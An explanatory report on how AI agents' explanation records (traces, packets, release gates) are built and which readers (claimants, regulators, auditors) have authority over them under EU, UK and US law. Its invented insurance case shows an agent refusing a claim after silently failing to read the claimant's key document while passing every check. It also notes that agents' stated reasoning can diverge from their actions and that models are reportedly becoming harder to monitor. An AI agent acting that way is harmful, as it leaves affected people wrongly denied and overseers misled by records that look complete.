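# Who reads AI agents' explanations, and with what authority

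## What an agent's explanation record contains and who might read it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps. It makes a plan, calls tools such as search engines and databases, stores notes in memory and acts on what it finds. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings and write software, often without a person watching each step.

Researchers have proposed that every consequential run of an AI agent should leave a structured record of its actions and the reasons for them, so that someone can work out what the agent did when it gets something wrong. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to log their own activity in detail, although in practice outsiders still see little of how they operate. Proposals differ over who should read the record. Some favour the person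 whom the decision affects, others an outside authority or the organisation that runs the agent. Some critics consider explanations the wrong safeguard.

### From a single prediction to a run

Most methods for explaining AI were developed for systems that give one answer to one input, such as a classifier that reads a job advertisement and labels it as an IT job or not. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write such a system as y = f(x), where x is the advertisement, y is the label and f is a fixed rule that maps one to the other. The standard methods explain the label by scoring how much each word in the advertisement influenced it.

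Chaduvula and colleagues write an agent's run as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it observes. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop that joins these terms. The agent chooses an action based on its current state, observes the result, and updates the state before choosing again. If the agent misreads a result at the second step, the error therefore enters the third state and can influence every later choice.

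Chaduvula and colleagues describe failures of this sort in simulated airline customer service. The agent's picture of a booking drifts away from the real booking while each step still looks reasonable, until a last tool call does damage that the agent cannot repair. Scoring the words of the final answer would not locate the fault. One has to ask why the agent chose this tool, dropped that plan or failed to recover from an error, and those are questions about the trajectory. (Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model judge the traces, so their results do not settle how well people read them.)

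A trace is the stored log of an agent's trajectory. It holds the tool calls, their results, the messages and any reasoning the model wrote down. The written reasoning needs caution because it is the agent's own report and can differ from what produced the behaviour. Researchers call the degree of match between the two faithfulness. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend setting each stated intention beside the action that followed it, so that a reader can see where they differ.

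### Interpretability, explainability, auditability

Raza and colleagues use "transparency" as an umbrella term for three concepts that recur in this literature: interpretability, explainability and auditability. They define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal mechanisms, which mainly concerns developers, researchers and auditors. Explainability is the capacity to give reasons for an output that are meaningful to the people who rely on the system or are affected by it. Auditability lets another party verify the record, reproduce the result and trace where each piece came from.

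These terms have no settled definitions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the US standards body NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of its purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the survey's usage. If a contract required "explainability" without defining it, a supplier could comply by providing either an engineer's diagram or a letter to a customer.

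### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An explanation packet is a structured record of one run that joins a readable summary to the evidence behind it. Raza and colleagues propose one called the Minimal Explanation Packet (MEP), which the system would produce for each decision. They include a sample for an agent that answers questions about images.

The packet opens with a short summary of the plan, including the main decision points and the alternatives the agent rejected. The sample lists one rejected alternative, a web search tool, and gives only its name, so a reader learns that the agent passed over a web search but not why.

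The next field lists the evidence, with an identifier for each document the agent retrieved and a hash of the source. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different string, so a later reader can check that the document is still the one the agent used. The tool traces follow, with the inputs, outputs and errors of each call. They are probably the most useful field for someone looking for a mistake, because they record what happened independently of what the model wrote about it.

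A fourth field lists the policies that the run triggered, such as a safety rule that blocked an action, and any disparities between groups of people. The sample reports disparities of 0.02 for a gender proxy and 0.01 for an age proxy. Next come timestamps and two cryptographic signatures, one for the agent and one for the operator. These help show who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was true or complete when it was signed. The final field estimates resource use where the equipment allows. The sample lists 0.0034 kilowatt-hours, 1.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and four computing steps. These figures will rarely matter to a person disputing a decision.

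All of these fields depend on which states and events developers decide to log before deployment, because a packet cannot contain evidence that nobody captured. Raza and colleagues' table of requirements lists memory access patterns and snapshots of the agent's state, yet their formal definition of the packet covers only goal, plan, tool traces, policies and outcomes, and the sample has no memory entry. If an agent treated a customer differently because of a note it stored a month ago, such a packet would omit the entry needed to explain why.

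Chaduvula and Raza worked on both the survey and *From Features to Actions*, which defines a second version of the MEP. This version has three parts: the explanation, the linked evidence and context, and verification signals such as the result of replaying the run. The survey instead puts most of its checking in a gate outside the packet.

### The release gate

The gate stands between the agent's decision and its release. Raza and colleagues give it as a few lines of pseudo-code:

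1. The system assembles the packet from the trace, using the fields that the design specification requires.
2. If the packet lacks a signature, or its hash does not match the trace, the decision fails.
3. If the agreement between plan and trace is below a threshold τ, the decision fails.
4. If the disparity between groups is above a tolerance ε, the decision fails.
5. Otherwise the system logs the packet and releases the decision with it.

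On failure the system flags the decision, notifies a human and rolls back.

This is a sensible sketch, but it leaves several details open. Both τ and ε are inputs, so whoever configures the gate decides how strict it is. The pseudo-code calculates disparity between groups from the trace of one decision, but such a disparity normally shows up only over many. A builder would have to bring in other records or rerun the case with the applicant's details changed. Rollback is much harder for a payment the agent made halfway through the run than for an unsent letter. The pseudo-code also doesn't specify which human to notify or what that person may do.

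The checks also concern the record more than the merits of the decision. For example, Raza and colleagues propose scoring faithfulness by dividing the number of cited documents that the agent retrieved by the total number it cited. An agent that retrieved three of the four documents it cited scores 0.75. If it retrieved all four, it scores 1, even if none of them supports what it wrote.

### Five classes of reader

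Raza and colleagues want one shared body of evidence presented in several ways, because a faithful trace can overwhelm a lay reader and an easy-to-read summary can mislead. They distinguish five classes of reader.

| Class of reader | Needs | What the reader would receive |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Understandable explanations, clear status, recourse | Plain-language summaries, progress indicators, ways to appeal |
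| Developers | Error diagnosis and improvement of the system | Full traces, results of probes into the model, failure statistics |
| Auditors | Reproducible evidence that links outcomes to decisions | Signed packets, replay, hash verification |
| Regulators | Proof of compliance, incident records | Regulatory reports, risk assessments, incident logs |
| Affected third parties | Aggregate transparency, visible impact, recourse | Population-level reports, fairness dashboards, appeal portals |

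Only the auditors' row lists the signed packet itself, although another table in the survey marks the packet as serving everyone. Under the last row, people who are subject to an agent's decision but don't use the agent would get statistics about the whole population and a place to appeal. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which statistics do not provide.

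The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent in its own work, has no row. The survey's list of symbols puts operators in the same class as developers. This grouping is strange, because the operator signs the packet and would usually employ the person whom the gate notifies.

Raza and colleagues call their framework "conceptual rather than empirically validated" and acknowledge that they have not shown, with users or in deployment, that it improves transparency. They propose an experiment that would give some readers structured packets, others raw traces and others only the agent's output, then compare how well and how quickly each group diagnoses a fault.

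### What gives a reader authority

The table sets out what each reader would see but includes little about what any of them could do next. The most useful account of that predates AI agents. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's paper on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

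The last condition is the contentious one, because some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that without the possibility of sanctions, there is only a "non-committal provision of information". The possibility is enough, even if the forum never imposes any. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often obtain redress. Consequences can include fines, lost reputations and a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the decision. They can also come from someone other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament acts on the report.

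On this account, transparency is only a precondition of accountability, since publishing a record does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The release gate also falls short of accountability, which Bovens treats as one of several forms of control. A gate that automatically blocks a decision controls the agent without anyone having to justify anything.

In this report, a reader's authority means the power to demand answers, to judge the conduct described, and to change the outcome or impose a penalty. A reader may have only some of these powers. For example, a reader who can demand answers and judge the conduct may still have to persuade someone else to act.

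The actor has to be a person or an organisation, usually the provider that developed the system or the deployer that uses it, even though the packet describes the agent's conduct. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons why the agent can't be the actor. Nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse, so it lacks the capacities that being accountable presupposes. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research agenda for agents that give accounts and demand them from others. Such agents might well be able to explain their conduct, but a fine would still take nothing from them, because they own no property.

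Often several people could be responsible for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When a decision passes through many people, outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it sort out the blame internally. With agents, the contributors may belong to different companies, so there may be no single organisation to hold to account.

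### An invented case: the refused insurance claim

This case and its figures are invented. A pipe bursts in Dana Petrov's kitchen, and she claims 8,400 euros from her home insurer. She attaches six photographs and a plumber's report stating that a joint failed suddenly. Her policy covers sudden bursts and excludes gradual leaks. She never deals with an agent herself. A claims handler gives her file to the insurer's agent, built by a software company. That agent sends the photographs to a second agent, which belongs to a damage-assessment firm. The insurer refuses the claim. An abridged version of its packet follows.

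| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse claim; cause is a gradual leak, which the policy excludes |
| Plan | Read claim form; read plumber's report; obtain damage assessment; check policy terms; decide. Rejected alternative: send an inspector |
| Evidence | Claim form, six photographs, policy terms, each with a hash |
| Tool traces | Plumber's report: error, unreadable file. Assessment firm's agent: received six photographs, returned "gradual leak, confidence 0.58" |
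| Policies and disparities | Triggered rule: refuse if policy excludes the cause. Gap between age groups: 0.01 |
| Signatures | Insurer's agent; insurer; 14:02 |
| Resource use | 0.004 kilowatt-hours |

The packet passes the gate. The signatures are present and the hashes match. If plan–trace agreement means the share of planned steps that the agent completed, its score is four out of five, or 0.8, which is above the insurer's τ of 0.75. The disparity of 0.01 is below an ε of 0.05. So the refusal goes out, although the agent never read the plumber's report.

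The assessment firm's agent produced its own packet. It shows that the agent examined only four of the photographs because two exceeded a size limit, and one of those two showed the split joint. The insurer's packet contains only the reply. Raza and colleagues suggest linking the packets of cooperating agents so that a reader can trace a result from one to the next, which would help here if the reader had access to both.

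The claims handler is the end user and would receive a plain-language summary, perhaps "refused because the damage was gradual". That summary reports the agent's conclusion accurately but doesn't reveal that the agent left the file unread. A handler who opened the tool traces would see the error and could ask for a fresh decision, if the insurer allows it.

The software company would learn more from the full trace. Its engineers would see that the agent carried on after failing to open a document, and could make it stop and request another copy. This would help later claimants but not Petrov, because the software company has no power over the insurer's decisions. The insurer can withdraw the refusal tomorrow and demand an explanation from the assessment firm. The survey puts developers and operators in one class, which groups a reader who cannot change the outcome with the reader who can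 change it most easily. But the insurer's own conduct is also in question, and no outside forum is involved when it reads its own packet.

Suppose the insurer hires an auditor. The auditor could verify the signatures and replay the run up to the point where it reached the assessment firm. Given enough other packets, the auditor could also count the refusals that followed an unreadable file, which might be the most valuable finding from these records. The auditor could recommend changes but would depend on the insurer or a regulator to impose them.

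An insurance regulator comes closest to Bovens's forum, if the law lets it demand records from both companies and fine them. Under the survey's scheme, however, it would receive compliance reports and incident logs, and a refusal that passed every check is unlikely to be logged as an incident. The regulator would have no particular reason to ask for this packet until an audit or a run of complaints pointed to it. It might also be able to impose only a fine, leaving a court to order any payment.

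Petrov is the affected third party. A fairness dashboard would show her how the insurer treats age groups, and the figure of 0.01 would look reassuring. An appeal portal would let her object, but she would have to guess what had gone wrong. If she saw the line about the unreadable file, she could resend the report the same afternoon. She would still need the insurer to reopen the claim, or an ombudsman or court to take it up.

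## The view that the affected person should read it

In the invented case, the insurer refused Dana Petrov's claim even though its agent had never read her plumber's report. People who want the affected person to be the main reader have this kind of mistake in mind. She has the strongest motive to look for the error, and she already has the report needed to correct it.

### The case for a right to reasons

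One defence of this view starts from the right to challenge significant decisions, which Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, regard as a core principle of the rule of law. They argue that people should keep that right when software makes or shapes the decision, even if the decision-maker is a private company. Their model is due process, the part of American constitutional law that generally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before taking away something important, such as a welfare benefit.

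Anyone who grants a right to contest a decision should also grant a right to the reasons for it. To contest a decision is to tell someone who can change it why it is wrong. If Petrov knows only that the insurer thinks the damage was gradual, she can only repeat that the pipe burst suddenly, which she already said on her claim form. A right to contest would help her very little without the insurer's reasons.

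The weak point is the premise that the affected person has a right to contest the decision. Private companies turn people down every day without a hearing, and few of us think a shop must justify refusing a supplier. Petrov's position is stronger than the supplier's because she has a contract and cannot claim for her burst pipe from another insurer. A rejected applicant for a loan or a job has no such contract. The best reply on the applicant's behalf is probably that many companies may buy the same assessment, so one mistaken score can lead several lenders to reject the same person.

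Some defenders of this view don't appeal to agents' mistakes. They argue that giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can weigh them and answer back, whereas a bare refusal leaves her nothing to do but comply. This argument would hold even if agents became more accurate than claims handlers. It also sets a demanding standard, because an invented reason would not show her respect even if it satisfied her. But it gives little guidance on how much an insurer should spend on explaining a correct refusal of a forty-euro claim.

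A more practical argument is that affected people know things the file lacks. They may know, for example, that the address is out of date, that the missed payments belong to a relative with the same name, or that the plumber's report exists. They are much less able to notice that an agent misapplied a policy clause or treats older customers worse, because one person's circumstances may not reveal either fault. Even so, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns AI in government, points out that a dispute over one decision can uncover an error that affects many people.

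American proposals had concentrated on audits and other system-wide rules. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest as well. They look for models in four existing schemes: the EU's rules on automated decisions, its "right to be forgotten", American copyright takedown notices and disputes over credit card charges. The credit card scheme is the most encouraging for this view. A cardholder who disputes a charge doesn't need an explanation of how the bank's software works, because she can check the merchant, date and amount on her statement against what she knows she bought.

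Explanations of AI systems often lack that kind of fact. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) drew on eleven surveys of the field to sort the contents of explanations into ten kinds of information, and matched each kind with what a person could do in response. They link contesting a decision to several kinds, including information from outside the system, such as the interest rates other banks charge, and the system's assumptions about its users, such as those that come from training on applicants in a different region. At most two of the papers they examined mentioned either kind, while almost all covered how the model worked and how it treated the individual. Mansi and Riedl reviewed literature and tested nothing on users, but their findings suggest that researchers have given little thought to what a person needs in order to object.

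### What the GDPR requires

In the EU, the main source of a right to reasons is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how the personal data is used.

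Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase is vague, and a right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. Scholars therefore argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely ended that argument. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which hardly explained why she had failed the assessment.

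The Court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should learn how it used them. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex.

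Under the ruling, a mathematical formula also isn't enough of an explanation, nor is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person wouldn't find either one concise or intelligible. So an insurer that sent Petrov its whole explanation packet would probably fail the test. The packet is better understood as the evidence someone uses to write the explanation. For profiling, the Court suggested telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

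It is less clear how CK could check that the explanation she receives is true. The Austrian court that referred the case had appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures. It required the agency to explain why the good score it had sent her differed from the bad one it had used. But if the explanation is a short account in plain language, written by the company whose conduct is in question, she still has to take much of it on trust.

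### Who weighs a claim of trade secrecy

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy relieved it of any duty to say more. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The authority or court must decide case by case, so the Court held that the GDPR rules out laws like Austria's, which as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

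This division of labour is sensible because the company no longer judges its own claim, and a competitor cannot obtain a scoring formula by posing as a disappointed customer. But it means the affected person is no longer the only reader, and in the hardest cases she may not be the main one. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and more work for authorities.

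CK's case shows how slow the process can be. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. CK challenged the refusal, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won. The case then had to go back to Vienna, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves national judges to decide the dispute.

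The GDPR provisions may also change. DORDA, an Austrian law firm, notes that the European Commission's November 2025 "omnibus" package to simplify digital law covers the GDPR as well as the AI Act. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators should agree on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027.

### Article 86 of the AI Act, condition by condition

The GDPR leaves a large gap because Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so it does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes this gap.

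Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, including those where a member of staff makes the final decision. The system must belong to one of the categories in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 excludes one of these categories, critical infrastructure, which includes the control of electricity supply. It does not apply to Petrov's case, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

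As under the GDPR, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It must also affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording gives weight to her view of the harm, so a deployer could not easily refuse a request merely because it disagreed with her.

She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter might have to say, for instance, that an agent ranked 300 applications, that a manager read only the top twenty, and that hers came 140th because the agent found no evidence of a required licence. The GDPR requires an account of the logic of the automated processing, but this explanation would also cover what the manager did, which is often what an applicant most wants to know.

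The deployer has to provide the explanation and cannot just refer her to the software company. This works well when one organisation both runs the system and takes the decision, but less well in CK's situation. The credit agency ran the scoring system, but it was the phone operator that refused the contract, and the operator may only have bought a score. Each could argue that Article 86 did not apply to it.

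Two further paragraphs narrow the right. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, the GDPR has provided that right for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will matter mainly where a human was involved. Article 86 also gives no right to contest the decision, so the rejected applicant could learn that the agent had overlooked her licence and still have no right under it to make the recruiter reconsider.

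### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and delayed some of its heaviest duties. For Annex III systems, it moved the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so going by chapter numbers alone, it would already apply.

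But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the delayed part of Chapter III, as is the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Until December 2027, a deployer who received a request would therefore have no applicable test for deciding whether its system was high-risk.

Someone who wanted an explanation today could reply that Article 86 only needs a list to refer to, and Annex III already provides one. She could add that lawmakers justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and national authorities that weren't fully set up, but a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her.

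These points are reasonable, but Article 111(2), which the European Union also rewrote in July, seems to defeat them. It covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III begins to apply to them. Apart from its prohibited practices, the Act applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Chapter III begins to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027, and every such system in use today predates that, so on the plain wording no deployer of one yet owes anybody an explanation under Article 86.

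Under the same wording, a bank that adopts a credit-scoring agent in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never come under Article 86. The recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. Companies often change their agents by replacing the underlying model or adding tools, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change of design.

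There is little open disagreement about this, mainly because the available commentary has barely addressed it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers that predates the amendment, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date. Two law firms, SRD Rechtsanwälte in *Digital Omnibus AI* and Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), set out the new timetable without mentioning Article 86. SRD warns against assuming that everything has been postponed and advises checking the date for each duty, which is good advice but doesn't settle the date for Article 86. Anyone who wants reasons before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

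### Britain, American lenders and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies now have much more freedom to automate significant decisions, although tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but are not bound by it. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about the new provisions until 29 May 2026.

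Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit either to state their specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she may ask for them. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so nobody has to establish whether a machine was involved. But the reasons can be thin, because the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The Act gives the applicant no right to have the lender reconsider, although a separate law lets her dispute errors in her credit report.

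California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved in September 2025, come closer to the European model. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. When an affected person asks, a business must explain the system's logic and how it produced their result. It must also let people opt out in advance unless an exception applies, such as when they can appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision. A business may leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas a European company would have to submit them to an authority or court. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

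Petrov's refusal is a useful test of how far these rules reach, supposing that her insurer operated in each place.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Status | Petrov's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions with no real human involvement | Applies; revision under negotiation | Covered if the claims handler merely passed it on |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on Annex III systems, with or without a human | Probably no effect before December 2027 | Not covered |
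| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 | Covered on the same condition |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, however made | In force since the 1970s | Not covered |
| California's regulations | Automated decisions on lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | Existing users must comply by January 2027 | Not covered |

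Her best hope of an explanation under these rules therefore depends on how little the claims handler did. If the handler studied the file and agreed with the agent, Petrov would lose her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), even though the agent's mistake would be exactly the same. (Insurance law or her policy might still entitle her to reasons.)

### Which step is the decision?

All of these laws assume an identifiable decision. A credit score fits that assumption well enough, because a lender enters data and gets back a number. But an agent's run contains many choices. In Petrov's case, the agent planned its work, carried on after failing to open a file, chose to ask another company's agent instead of sending an inspector, accepted an answer with a confidence of 0.58 and applied an exclusion in the policy. The July amendment to the AI Act mentions agentic AI only in a new annex,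 in a list of codes used to determine which certification bodies may assess which systems.

The refusal is the obvious thing to explain, since only it changes the claimant's legal position. But if the insurer had to explain only the refusal, it could truthfully tell her that it refused the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks, without mentioning the unread report.

Under European case law, a company can also owe an explanation for a step before the final decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had never refused her anything. By the same reasoning, the reply "gradual leak, confidence 0.58" might count as a decision, and the damage-assessment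 firm would have to explain it. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA's scores predicted a person's behaviour, whereas this assessment concerns a pipe. The firm might also be acting purely on the insurer's instructions. The insurer would then remain the controller and have to answer for both the assessment and its own decision, provided it could obtain the firm's records.

Treating every step as a decision would go too far. Petrov would receive separate reasons for opening the claim form and for checking the policy terms, which is close to the step-by-step description that the Court of Justice rejected as unintelligible. It seems better to treat the refusal as the decision and to count an earlier step as one of its reasons if a different result at that step might well have changed the refusal. The explanation would then include the unread report and the damage assessment, but not when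 the agent checked the policy.

The test is harder to apply to an agent than to a credit score. With a fixed scoring rule, the agency can change one figure, recalculate and report the difference. An agent may act differently on two runs with identical documents, and if the plumber's report had been readable, it might have dropped the damage assessment. The insurer would therefore have to rerun the case several times with the report included. If the agent approved the claim in seventeen of twenty reruns, the insurer could tell Petrov that the missing report probably made the difference. But nobody sent an inspector, so the insurer could not tell him what one would have found.

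A short letter could give her a useful reason. It would say that the insurer refused the claim because an automated assessment of her photographs suggested a gradual leak, that the system could not open the plumber's report, and that she can send the report again and have a named person reconsider. All of this except the offer to reconsider comes from the packet. The point about the report matters most, and a careless explanation would omit it. The Court's test concerns which personal data the controller used. For agents, an explanation should also list anything relevant that the person supplied but the agent did not use.

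Some people never receive a letter. A recruiter's agent might search a database of 5,000 profiles and write to thirty candidates, and the other 4,970 would have no reason to suspect that anyone had considered them. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people when they use fully automated decisions of this sort, but the people affected may see only a line in a privacy notice. A right to request an explanation is of little use to people who don't know about the decision.

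The aggregate reports and appeal portals that Raza and colleagues propose for affected third parties fit these laws poorly. Where the GDPR applies, they would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because neither would tell Petrov why the insurer refused her claim. Affected people need a summary of the run that affected them, whether or not they use the agent. Providing one is not difficult, since the evidence is already in the packet.

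The aggregate reports would still be useful. A report on all refusals could show Petrov whether the insurer's agent often refuses claims after failing to open a file, which she cannot tell from her own letter. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Claimants with such a right could use the figures to challenge the insurer's practice as a whole, and its other customers would not each have to find out for themselves that the agent had left a document unread.

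## The view that outside authorities should read it

Even a careful letter could not show Petrov how many other claimants had lost money because the agent did not read a document. People who want regulators, auditors or workers' representatives to be the main readers are mostly concerned about those other claimants.

### What many records reveal

Suppose the agent handled 5,000 water-damage claims last year and failed to open a document in 200 of them. The insurer refused 120 of those claims (60%) and 1,200 of the other 4,800 (25%). Someone with all 5,000 packets could find that gap in an afternoon, but no single claimant could. The gap would be a good reason to rerun a few dozen cases with the documents included. It would not prove that the unread documents caused the refusals, because people who send poor scans may also have weaker claims.

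Complaints can't replace this comparison, because people complain about only some mistakes. Hardly anyone objects when an agent overpays them, for example. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in other industries and finds that complaints are informative but uneven. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, so an inspector who followed only complaints would spend too little time there.

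An outside authority can also employ specialists and ask follow-up questions. Petrov may dispute one insurance claim in ten years, while a regulator's engineer could read packets from six insurers in a month and learn what a suspicious one looks like. But this expertise takes some work to build. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

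Even an expert body with plenty of data may not make the right comparison. NIST, the US standards body, tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. It started only after outside researchers published an audit called *Gender Shades*, and then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The case for outside readers is therefore stronger if several readers with different interests have access to the records than if one agency holds them all.

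### National authorities under the AI Act

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products such as toys and machinery against EU rules. The AI Act gives them the same job for AI systems. Article 74 requires providers of high-risk systems to give them full access to documentation and to training and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient.

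Article 77 adds a second group of readers, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They can obtain documentation required by the Act if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether someone broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This is probably their most useful power. An equality body that suspected a recruiter's agent of bias could ask for the same application to be run under forty different names, a test that a rejected applicant couldn't arrange.

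Both articles are better suited to assessing a system than a single run. Technical documentation describes how a recruiter's agent ought to behave, but only the trace shows that on 3 March it skipped an applicant's second page. An authority that read only the documentation could conclude that the agent complied with every requirement without learning of the skipped page. The Act deals with logs separately.

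Like Article 86, these powers over high-risk systems have little effect before December 2027. But the authorities are already responsible for policing prohibited practices. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

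In several countries it is not yet clear who would receive the complaint. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) relays Politico's reporting that sixteen states were still late in November 2026. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions.

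Some countries will divide the work among several authorities. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* describes a Romanian government proposal to make the communications regulator the main authority, alongside the financial supervisor, the central bank and the data protection authority. This helps because a bank supervisor knows what a normal loan refusal looks like. But if an agent checks a customer's credit and then books her a phone contract, two authorities could each read only half of the run.

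### The Commission's powers over models

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks and include the language models on which companies build agents. Its enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require a provider to produce documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

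The European Commission sent its first binding requests on 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that year's safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

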